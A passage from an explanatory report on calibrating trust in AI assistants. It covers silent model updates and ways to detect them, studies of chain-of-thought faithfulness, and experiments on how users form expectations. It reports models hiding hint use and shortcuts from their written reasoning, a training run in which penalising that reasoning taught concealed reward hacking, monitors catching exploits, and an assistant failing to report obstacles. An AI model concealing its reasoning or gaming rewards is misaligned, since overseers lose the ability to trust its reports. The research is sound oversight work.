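Abraham and Bucknall's clearest example of a name whose underlying model changes is deepseek-chat, which developers used to reach DeepSeek's main chat model. DeepSeek's *Change Log* lists ten versions behind that name from May 2024 to December 2025, or about one every two months. In September 2025 two upgrades came a week apart, so an accountant asking 20 questions a day would have had only 140 answers from the first before the second replaced it.

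DeepSeek published the name and date of each version, so none of these updates was silent. A customer who followed the log would have known when to start a new record, but one who saw only the unchanged name in their software would have kept adding to the old one.

A version number in the name doesn't guarantee a fixed model either. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 and announced on 8 October that requests for it now went to gemini-3.8-flash. In September, DeepSeek retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash.

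Developers have objected most strongly when the model's name included a date. In *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction*, a May 2025 thread on Google's developer forum, one developer complained that Google had redirected gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25 to a version from 6 May without notice. Others reported slow responses and broken applications, while a few replied that Google had never promised stability for preview models. One user discovered the switch from a version field in the response, which gave the newer model's name. Another would have preferred the old model to go offline, because developers notice an outage at once but can spend hours debugging problems caused by a redirect.

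### Detecting a change from token probabilities

If a provider doesn't announce a change, outsiders have to detect it from the model's responses. Checking answers for accuracy is slow. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the probabilities a model assigns when generating a single token. Retraining on one subject usually alters all of a model's weights, so it tends to shift these probabilities even for a meaningless request.

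They send the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the most likely candidates for that token. Providers return between five and 20 candidates. The values vary slightly between requests, partly because of rounding, so one response isn't enough.

The test compares ten responses from one date with ten from another. For each candidate token *i*, it takes the average log probability on the first date, *a*ᵢ, and on the second, *b*ᵢ. If a token is missing from one response's list, the lowest value on that list stands in for it. The size of the change is the average gap over all *m* tokens:

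*S* = (1/*m*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|.

Suppose three tokens average −0.2, −2.0 and −4.0 in March, and −0.5, −1.6 and −4.5 in April. The gaps are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, so *S* is 0.4. To test whether chance could explain this, the tester shuffles the twenty responses into two random groups of ten, computes *S* again, and repeats this many times. If hardly any shuffles give a value as high as 0.4, the model or the system running it has probably changed.

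Chauvin and colleagues tried the test on 290 altered copies of five small open models. On average, it scored an altered model higher than an unaltered one 91.5% of the time. The figure was 87.8% for a test of 100 algebra questions and 67.0% for a comparison of longer responses. The lead over the algebra test is within the margin of error, but the new method did better on very small changes, including a single step of fine-tuning. At GPT-4.1's prices, a year of hourly monitoring with the new method costs about $0.14 per model, compared with $332 for the algebra questions and $146 for the longer responses.

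They then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is one model as offered by one provider.

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of monitoring | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
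| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with public weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four of the providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

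OpenAI's endpoints seem steadier than most. At the average rate for all providers, 0.86 changes per endpoint per year, 6.9 years of monitoring would have found about six changes. But the rule for counting a change was much stricter than in the laboratory. *S* had to exceed 1.0, which means that a typical token's probability had changed by a factor of about 2.7, and it also had to be far above the endpoint's usual variation. The monitoring could therefore have missed a modest update. The result covers models that developers request by name, so it is not evidence that ChatGPT stayed the same.

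A detected change may not matter. On one Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed but their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software split text into tokens. New processors can also trigger an alarm, and so can a retrained model that gets payroll deadlines wrong. The method can't distinguish between these causes, so an alarm is mainly a reason to run more expensive tests. The method can also miss a change that doesn't affect the first token, such as a setting that shortens answers at busy times.

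The more serious limit is that many providers withhold token probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from more than 60 providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded returned these probabilities. The method also can't monitor GPT-6 Astra.

### Detecting a change from text alone

A follow-up, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), detects changes without token probabilities by using the near-ties between tokens that make answers vary at a temperature of 0. The method sends random one-token requests three times each and keeps those that get more than one reply. For these requests, even a tiny change in the weights can make the model return the same one of the tied tokens every time.

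Each later check sends five of these requests three times each. If two tokens are exactly tied, all three replies to a request will match by chance a quarter of the time, but this happens with all five requests only about once in 1,000 checks. Chauvin and colleagues also counted a shift only if it lasted at least four days. Daily checks of 53 endpoints over 23 days found eight changes. One matched a public notice from the host Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Checking these mostly cheap endpoints hourly would cost about $0.52 a year per endpoint.

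The method requires access to the first token the model writes and a temperature at or near 0, so it is poorly suited to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that works on newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It was designed for customers of resellers, because resellers have a financial incentive to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. The test repeatedly asks a model to pick from a short list of numbers, letters or colours. Each model picks some options more often than others, so the tester can compare the counts with those from the official service. An audit takes 250 requests and costs less than five cents. Detection rates were high across 240 pairings of a claimed model with a substitute. A developer could use the same comparison to check this month's service against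 last month's.

But a new system prompt or setting can also change the counts, even if the model stays the same. *CertClaim* (2026) raises this objection to a broader group of tests that compare a service with one reference set-up, because an honest provider's change can look like a substitution. This matters more for catching fraud than for calibrating trust, since a new system prompt can also make a track record a less reliable guide. A dishonest reseller could also learn to recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model.

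Cryptography could make such tricks harder. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose in *IMMACULATE* to check a small share of requests with verifiable computation, which lets a customer confirm that the provider ran the model it promised. In their experiments, this reduced the amount of text a server could process by less than 1%. Customers can't add the system themselves, so providers would have to adopt it.

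### What pinning a snapshot fixes

Developers can avoid moving aliases by pinning a snapshot, which means writing its name into their software. If the provider keeps its promise not to change the snapshot, the whole track record comes from one model. Pinning is the best protection available, but people who use a chatbot can seldom do it.

Pinned snapshots are eventually retired. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, and as little as two weeks for a preview. GPT-4.1 is getting only three months' notice, from October 2026 to January 2027. OpenAI will shut down the GPT-5 snapshot of 7 August 2025 on 11 December 2026. An accountant who had checked 20 of its answers every day between those dates without finding a mistake would have about 9,800 correct answers, enough to make a failure rate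 above 0.03% implausible, but would then have to start again with another model.

Pinning a model also doesn't stop the rest of the product from changing. Anthropic tells customers who see unexpected differences from a previously stable model that an update to the surrounding infrastructure is the most likely cause. Some requests can even be routed to a different model from the one the customer chose. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, when requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, look like possible cyberattacks, automated monitors send them to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI expected this to affect very little traffic, but a professional software security tester could have many requests rerouted and blame the wrong model for the results. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a statement that appears to come from OpenAI describes plans to notify users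 when their requests are rerouted.

The same model can also behave differently from one host to another. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't. Together AI publishes the numerical precision at which it runs the open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, another host, does not. Lower precision saves money and can change the answers. Hosts also retire models on different dates. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, 143 days before the date listed by Amazon's Bedrock, so a developer could have kept the model longer by moving there. But the model's record on Anthropic's service would then have been weaker evidence of how it would behave, because Amazon's servers and settings may differ.

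### What disclosure rules ask

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to document them and includes duties to monitor models after release. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which the European Commission published in 2025, gives more detail on documentation, monitoring and reporting updates. Abraham and Bucknall object that these rules often depend on whether a change is "material" or "substantial" without clearly defining either word. The Commission's guidelines suggest a threshold based on how much computing a modification uses, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning. A new system prompt can affect every answer, yet it takes almost no computing to introduce.

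Abraham and Bucknall would replace these terms with specific triggers. A company would have to repeat its full evaluation if a model's benchmark scores or refusals shifted past a set threshold, or if the model gained a dangerous capability. It would have to update its documentation if responses to a large set of prompts drifted too far. It would also have to log, within a fixed period, any change to components such as the system prompt, filters, router or computing budget. OpenAI's accidental cut to GPT-5.2 Thinking's reasoning time in January 2026 would probably have fallen under this last rule, but OpenAI could not have logged the cut until it noticed it.

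A company could game a fixed threshold by keeping a model steady on the prompts that regulators use while its behaviour drifts elsewhere, or by splitting a large change into several that each stay below the limit. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or giving qualified outsiders secret tests, but they accept that neither would eliminate the problem. The rule on components is harder to game because it depends on what the company did, not on a score. Outsiders would still struggle to check that the log was complete, because they can detect a change without being able to tell which component caused it.

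Some companies' contracts also discourage outside checks. Six of the nine companies have terms that ban benchmarking or could plausibly be read as banning it. Cohere, which scored well for disclosure, bans it explicitly. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause about competing products, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing, perhaps on condition that they explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider.

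## Tests of written reasoning: whether it shows why a model answered

Suppose the accountant had phrased all twenty questions as suggestions, such as "It's 31 January, isn't it?", and had suggested the right date each time. The assistant could have given twenty correct answers by recalling the deadlines or just by agreeing. The accountant would notice the difference only after suggesting a wrong date.

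Someone who knows why a system succeeded can judge whether it will succeed at a new task. If the assistant only agreed with the accountant, its record reflects how well the accountant knows the deadlines and can't predict how it will do on questions the accountant can't answer. Without reasons, the accountant can only check whether the twenty-first question resembles the first twenty, which it does whether or not the assistant was only agreeing.

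A model's written reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), seems to supply the missing reasons for its answer, and many researchers treat it as an explanation. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought also regarded them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of the 42 medical papers.

### How a model's reasons stay hidden

Nobody can read a model's reasons directly from its computation, which consists of billions of multiplications and additions. Some researchers are trying to translate parts of it into words. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) do this layer by layer for each token of the written reasoning, then train a classifier on the results to detect unfaithful text. Their method needs access to the model's internals, which customers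 of ChatGPT or Claude don't have.

A product may also withhold the reasoning text, as Claude Fable 5 does from developers by default. In *Massive Regression*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users complained that AI Studio, a tool for trying out Google's models, no longer showed Gemini's detailed reasoning. Sometimes there is little reasoning to show, because Google Cloud lets developers set how much some Gemini models reason, and the lowest setting keeps the reasoning as short as possible.

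Even the full text of the model's reasoning may not show what produced the answer. The assistant might write that it applied the filing rule for sole traders when it had actually copied the date from the question. The accountant could still look up the rule to confirm the date, but that wouldn't show that the assistant will apply the rule next time.

### The hint test

Researchers usually test faithfulness by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. For the accountant's assistant, the test would go like this:

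1. Ask a multiple-choice question without a hint and record the answer, say 31 January.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A tax professor believes the answer is 28 February."
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of those cases acknowledge the hint in the written reasoning.

The faithfulness rate is the number of acknowledgements divided by the number of switches. If a hint switches 30 answers out of 100 and the reasoning acknowledges the hint in 12 of those 30, the rate is 12/30, or 40%.

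Turpin and colleagues introduced this design in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models prompts with features that favoured one answer, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert. These features changed the answers, but the written reasoning didn't mention them. A critical essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, explains that if the reasoning stays roughly the same while the answer changes with the planted feature, the answer can't depend on the reasoning alone. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes later cases in which models wrote that they saw no hints in a question, even though their answers followed one.

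In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length, using six kinds of hint on questions from two standard exams. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in these tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the cases where a hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so the detail in an explanation did not show that it was complete.

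### A replication on twelve models

Young repeated the test on 12 open reasoning models, with 498 questions and similar hints. The five hints that added text to the question switched 10,276 answers in total. Two automated judges assessed the reasoning. One, Claude Sonnet 4, decided from the text whether the answer depended on the hint. The other first searched for telltale words such as "professor", counted any match as an acknowledgement, and left unclear cases to a panel of three models.

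| Hint | Answers switched | Acknowledged, according to Claude | Acknowledged, according to the keyword method |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A hidden tag contains the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
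| Someone got the answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The result in the professor's row depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but Claude judged that it relied on the professor's opinion in only about half the cases. A text can mention an expert's view and then argue for the same option on other grounds, and the reader can't tell whether the expert's view or the other grounds decided the answer.

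The two lowest rates in Claude's column are for the hints that most resemble ordinary conversation. People tell an assistant what an expert thinks or what it said last week much more often than they paste in a stolen answer key.

Some of the switches may have had nothing to do with the hint, in which case faithful reasoning wouldn't credit it. Young ran each question only once without a hint, and models can change their answers between runs even at a temperature of 0. With a sixth hint, which only moved the target option to the top of the list, 186 of nearly 6,000 answers switched. If all of those switches were due to chance, and chance switches were equally common with the other hints, chance would explain more than a quarter of the 650 switches in the first row.

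By Claude's count, the models acknowledged 70% of hints on average, with rates from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size hardly predicted its rate. DeepSeek-R1 scored 75%, almost double Anthropic's figure for it. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the judge was more lenient, and that the host may have updated DeepSeek-R1 between the two studies. The researchers therefore couldn't be sure that they had tested the same model.

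Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for solutions that relied on a plainly illogical step without admitting it. Human checkers confirmed such errors in 13 of 69 questions for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in five of 114 when it used its extended reasoning mode. When Claude rated the 69 solutions in a separate chat, it flagged an illogical step in all 13, but also in 40 others where people had confirmed no such error. This is therefore only weak evidence that the model could recognise the flaws it had passed over.

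### What readers miss when they see only the answer

Hiding the reasoning removes most acknowledgements of hints. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports on 10,506 cases in which 12 open models switched answers when given a hint. Only the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 55.4% of cases, only the answer did in 0.5%, and neither did in 11.8%. Overall, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in about 88% of cases and the answer in about 33%. A summary of the reasoning would help only if it kept the acknowledgement.

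The drop in mentions of the hint from reasoning to answer varies a lot between models. By Young's keyword counts, 93% of the reasoning texts from OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned the hint, but none of its answers did. For DeepSeek-R1, 96% of reasoning texts and 73% of answers mentioned it.

Young also describes a study by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. This is a problem for anyone keeping a track record, such as the accountant who suggests correct dates, because a success that came from outside help looks like the model's own work.

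### Omissions and false explanations

Reasoning that leaves out the hint may still be accurate in what it includes. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with unfaithful ones, since no short text can list everything that influenced an answer. They first reproduced the usual result on three small models, which failed to acknowledge the hint in at least 80% of switched answers. They then replaced the reasoning in those cases with three dots. In many settings more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one setting 60% did, so the reasoning had contributed to those answers without mentioning the hint.

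Zaman and Srivastava also sampled each question 128 times. With the professor's hint, the chance of at least one acknowledgement in 16 attempts rose to nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. More attempts made little difference when the hint was a hidden tag or a pattern of black squares. They take the rise as a sign that the models' accounts were incomplete. But the accountant reads only one run, and a model that acknowledges the hint in just one run out of seven would reach 91% over 16 runs.

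Only 36% of the acknowledgements that this study's automated judge reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated their tests of whether the reasoning mattered, using texts that contained none of the hint's words, their conclusions held.

Their distinction is fair, but it doesn't help much with trust. Suppose the assistant explains the filing rule correctly but doesn't mention that it would have given a different date if the accountant had suggested one. The explanation is true, but the accountant still misjudges how far to trust the assistant's next answer.

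### Easy tasks and hard ones

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that written reasoning can be useful for monitoring a model, even though people often conclude otherwise from such results. It points out that the hints in the usual tests are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down.

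METR gave three models maths problems they had failed in all ten attempts, along with clues to the answers. Some clues took work to decipher, such as a sum hidden in a note about a software change. A model that then solved the problem had almost certainly used the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex to use without written steps, METR found only three in which the reasoning plausibly left out both the steps and any mention of the clue.

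That count uses a relaxed definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's invented examples, a model works through the sum in the clue but writes that it saw the numbers in a dream. This counts as faithful because the calculation is visible, even though the stated source is false. Visible steps may be enough for someone looking for signs of sabotage, but an accountant checking whether a date came from this year's guidance needs to know the real source.

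METR also had OpenAI's o3 read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the model had used one. o3 caught 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those in which it hadn't. At those rates, if only one answer in 100 relied on a clue, about four out of five of o3's warnings would be false. The experiment also differed from normal use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to ignore the clues, so METR wrote a deliberately unnatural prompt to make the models use them.

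*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot, 2026) found a similar pattern in 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When given simple hints, models more often gave the hinted wrong answer without acknowledging the hint. The increase was 3 percentage points for the least affected models and 38 for GPT-5.5. When using the hint required a calculation, the largest increase was about 5 points.

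However, the tasks that require written steps vary by model. Most models in Dhoot's study needed them to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not. As models improve, written reasoning may become optional on tasks where it used to be necessary. So far, models have mostly kept writing it. For every combination of model and task, fewer than 30% of the runs that followed a complex hint failed to mention the hint.

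Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested written reasoning by damaging it. They took correct solutions from Gemma 2, a small open model, and altered one step in each, for example by changing a 2 to a 7. They then deleted everything after that step and made the model continue.

| Task | Accuracy before the change | Wrong answers after the change |
|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
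| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On school maths, the model nearly always reached the right answer despite the false step, so it evidently didn't depend on that part of the text. On hard reasoning, it gave a wrong answer after the false step about two times in five. Altered numbers alone led to 16 times as many wrong answers on a hard arithmetic task as on school maths, so the different kinds of false step used in the tasks don't explain the pattern.

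The accountant's deadlines are among the easy tasks. A model can recall a familiar date without working anything out, so the reasoning it writes above the date may have little to do with how it got the date. The accountant would do better to ask for a link to the official guidance and open it. Written steps should be more informative when the assistant reconciles two ledgers.

### When training changes what the text reveals

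Training shapes a model's written reasoning as well as its answers, so an update can change how much the reasoning discloses. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways to score well on a task without doing what its designers intended) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

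*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the words associated with them, fell by 61% during training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run, after Google had removed the reasoning from view, talk of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the fall.

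Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that 26% more signs of shortcuts means 26% more shortcuts. It would have mentioned 89 of the 100 at the start and 80 of the 126 at the end. A reader who counted only the shortcuts it mentioned would see a 10% drop, even though the total rose by 26%.

This was one small run, and no production model came out of it, so it isn't evidence that Gemini 4 conceals shortcuts. Google cites the accident to explain why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. But models can leave shortcuts out of their reasoning even without such a penalty. In the Anthropic study, when training for reward led models to exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

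Other kinds of training have the opposite effect. In *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), models learned to exploit faulty scoring rules, such as one that favoured answers that exceeded a word limit. A second model monitoring their reasoning caught 18% of these exploits on average. After the models were trained to describe what the scoring rule favoured, the monitor caught 85%.

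Two versions of a model can therefore produce reasoning that looks the same but carries different information. Reasoning that mentions no shortcut is better evidence that none was used if it comes from a model that mentions 89% of its shortcuts than from one that mentions 64%. Updates can also improve disclosure. In Young's results, DeepSeek's newer model acknowledged 90% of hints, compared with 75% for DeepSeek-R1. In both cases, a user who has learned how to read one version's reasoning has to learn again after an update. Users have few chances in everyday use to find out what the reasoning left out, as with the obstacles that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to report.

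### The comparison with people

People also often give wrong reasons for their own choices, and their colleagues trust them anyway. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly all said it hadn't.

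In one respect a model's reasoning is better than the shoppers' explanations. The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, whereas a model writes its steps before it answers, and on a hard enough task the answer depends on them. Researchers can also measure how often a model leaves out an influence by asking it the same question with and without a hint, which is harder to do with a shopper, who would remember the first round.

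But the accountant knows far better how to interpret a colleague. After a few years in the same office, the accountant can probably tell whether "I checked" means the colleague opened the guidance or vaguely remembers last year's dates. The accountant can also ask to see the page, and the colleague risks their professional reputation by bluffing. The colleague may be no better at explaining a preference than Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were at explaining why they chose one pair of stockings, but an overnight update won't change how often the colleague admits to guessing.

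## Experiments with people: how users form and revise expectations

Most users can't see why an assistant answered as it did, so they judge it by its answers. They have to work out which other tasks to trust it with after seeing a few successes and failures, and revise that judgement when the assistant fails or the company replaces the model. Psychologists and computer scientists have tested how well people do this, mostly in short online experiments with paid participants.

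### Guessing where else a model will succeed

An accountant who sees an AI assistant correctly explain a difficult rule about foreign trusts will probably expect it to know an ordinary filing date too. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call this step the human generalization function. They write it as *b*(*x* | *x*′, *f*), the probability a person assigns to model *f* answering question *x* correctly after seeing its answer to question *x*′.

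The function matters because people use such beliefs to decide what to give a model. A benchmark fixes its questions in advance, so a model's score is

Σ *p*(*x*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

where *p*(*x*) is the share of the test that question *x* makes up, and *t* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. When people choose the questions, the model's performance becomes

Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) *t*(*x*, *f*(*x*)),

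where *h*(*x* | *f*) is the share of *x* among the questions they give to model *f*. Because *h* depends on the model, a model that can answer more questions may still do worse on the ones people give it.

In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. A more capable model can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. People who see the arithmetic model fail at everything else will give it only arithmetic, and it will always be right. People who see the more capable model do multivariable calculus may assume it can do all of maths. If they give it equal amounts of all three subjects, a third of its answers will be wrong.

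Whether this leaves them worse off depends on how much harm errors do. Suppose a correct answer adds one unit of value and an error subtracts *c*. For every three questions, one from each subject, the more capable model yields 2 − *c*, while the arithmetic model yields 1 from the single question it receives. The less capable model is better whenever an error does more harm than a correct answer does good, as when a wrong date leads to a fine.

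To measure how people generalise, Vafa and colleagues collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 tasks, which ranged from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer one question correctly, saw a model's answer to a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so they trained a program to pick pairs that were likely to change people's estimates.

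A program that read both questions could predict fairly well whether people would change their minds. Wrong answers generally changed more minds than right ones. If a model correctly answered an easy question about colours, people rarely became more confident that it could answer a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer to the easy question often changed their expectations.

Language models don't always fit these patterns. The largest Llama 2 model worked out an economic quantity correctly but got a basic arithmetic question wrong. It also kept track of the players' positions in one football puzzle but got an almost identical puzzle wrong. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

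The researchers then scored eight models on how well each model's answers matched people's expectations. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 did best, with 0.569 out of 1, and the small model Alpaca did worst, with 0.466. They also scored the models for a cautious user who delegates a question only when at least 99% sure the model will get it right, so each wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one. GPT-4 then came last, with 0.379, and Alpaca came first, with 0.392. Vafa and colleagues conclude that short interactions can make people overconfident about larger models.

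The evidence for this reversal is thin. The gap between first and last place is 0.013, and the researchers calculated it from 500 pairs of questions, using a program's predictions of what people would believe. Because the score weights errors so heavily, it is almost entirely the average doubt people had about questions the model got wrong. The figures therefore imply that people gave every model, large or small, on average a little over a 60% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong. This failure to foresee errors is more striking than the small difference between models.

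These models are also several generations old, and current ones would get most of the survey's questions right. The same problem could still arise on harder tasks, where current models remain uneven. Vafa and colleagues add that how people generalise may change as they learn more about language models, and that their survey covers only what people infer from a single answer.

### Learning from feedback

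Regular users see hundreds of answers and can learn from each one. Biswas and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people worked with an AI system on grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial, participants saw the system's answer, decided whether to use it and found out whether it was right. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the system was to be right in future.

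Reports didn't change after 67.3% of the 7,200 trials. Across all trials, they moved about half as far as they would have under the Beta-Bernoulli rule, a ratio of 0.49. Among reports that did change, the ratio was 0.95, so the low average came largely from unchanged reports and much less from half-sized adjustments. Biswas and colleagues don't treat the higher ratio as evidence that people learn almost perfectly, because it excludes the reports that didn't change.

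They also caution that people may revise a belief without changing what they report. People may round their answers, get tired of the scale or ignore small changes. A small change is often all the evidence justifies. If the accountant is 90% confident in the assistant and gives that belief the weight of ten cases, one more success raises the estimate only to 91%, while a failure lowers it to 82%. Participants did change their reports more often when the outcome was surprising.

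Rounding is unlikely to explain everything, though. Some participants gave the same figure on every trial of each task. Like everyone else, they started about 30 percentage points away from the system's actual accuracy. They were still 30 points away at the end, while the other participants had reduced their error to 21 points. Participants who knew more about AI, or who had less general trust in automation, were no less likely to give the same figure throughout a task.

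People may learn faster when there is only one thing to learn. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people 50 trials with a system that judged one-second animations of coloured dots. The system named one colour as the most common and stated its confidence, and participants had to say whether it was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. The system was right half the time in all four groups of participants, but its confidence followed a different pattern in each.

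| The system's stated confidence | Correct judgements, first ten trials | Correct judgements, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| High when right, low when wrong | 62% | 86% |
| Too high overall | 55% | 87% |
| Too low overall | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed: low when right, high when wrong | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with the formula

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* log(*c* / (1 − *c*)),

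where *c* is the system's stated confidence and *v* is the chance the person gives it of being right. The person's general trust in the system is *b*, and *w* measures how strongly the person responds to its stated confidence. After each trial, *b* and *w* shift in proportion to the person's surprise, *g* − *v*, where *g* is 1 if the system was right and 0 if it was wrong. At first, people took a stated confidence of 50% to mean about a 65% chance of being right. After 50 trials with the overconfident system, they took it to mean about 13%.

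Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In the group that saw it, 44% of participants still judged at most 12 of the last 20 trials correctly, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. These participants had typically learned to ignore the system's confidence but not to invert it.

Participants in both experiments learned the right answer after every trial, and Li and Steyvers also kept the system's behaviour fixed. Users of a chat assistant often have neither advantage. The accountant may wait months for a letter from the tax office, and the company may have replaced the model by then. An update can also make a learned correction wrong. A user who has learned to read "50% sure" as 13% will badly undertrust a new version that is right half the time when it says "50% sure".

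### Judging answers without feedback

Users who aren't told the right answer have to judge a model's answer from its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers compared these judgements with each model's internal confidence, calculated from token probabilities that participants couldn't see.

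They measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. The models' internal confidence scored 75% to 78%, but people who read the models' usual explanations scored only 59% to 60%. The explanations conveyed little of the information that the models' probabilities contained about which answers were doubtful.

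On multiple-choice questions, people also overestimated the models' accuracy. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so GPT-3.5 was right on only 55% and PaLM 2 on 50%. People may therefore overestimate accuracy less in everyday use. Most participants also knew little about the subjects. When participants overrode a model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People who know the subject, such as an accountant judging an answer about tax, should do better.

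In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An update that makes an assistant wordier could therefore raise users' trust without making the assistant more accurate.

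### Noticing that a model has changed

Users who don't notice an update will keep applying what they learned from the old model. *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023) tested whether people notice such changes, using face recognition instead of a language model. Its 252 participants tried to identify the subjects of American Civil War portraits from lists of similar faces. Each participant did eight searches, and the software randomly used either a 2017 or a 2021 model for each one. After every search except the first, participants said whether the model had changed since the previous one.

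The old model returned an average of 378 faces per search and the new one 20, and the new one ranked true matches much higher. Although the screen showed the number of results from both searches, participants correctly judged whether the model had changed in only 49% of the 1,764 comparisons. They reported a change 57% of the time when the model had changed and 62% of the time when it hadn't, so a participant's impression of a change was no evidence that the model had changed.

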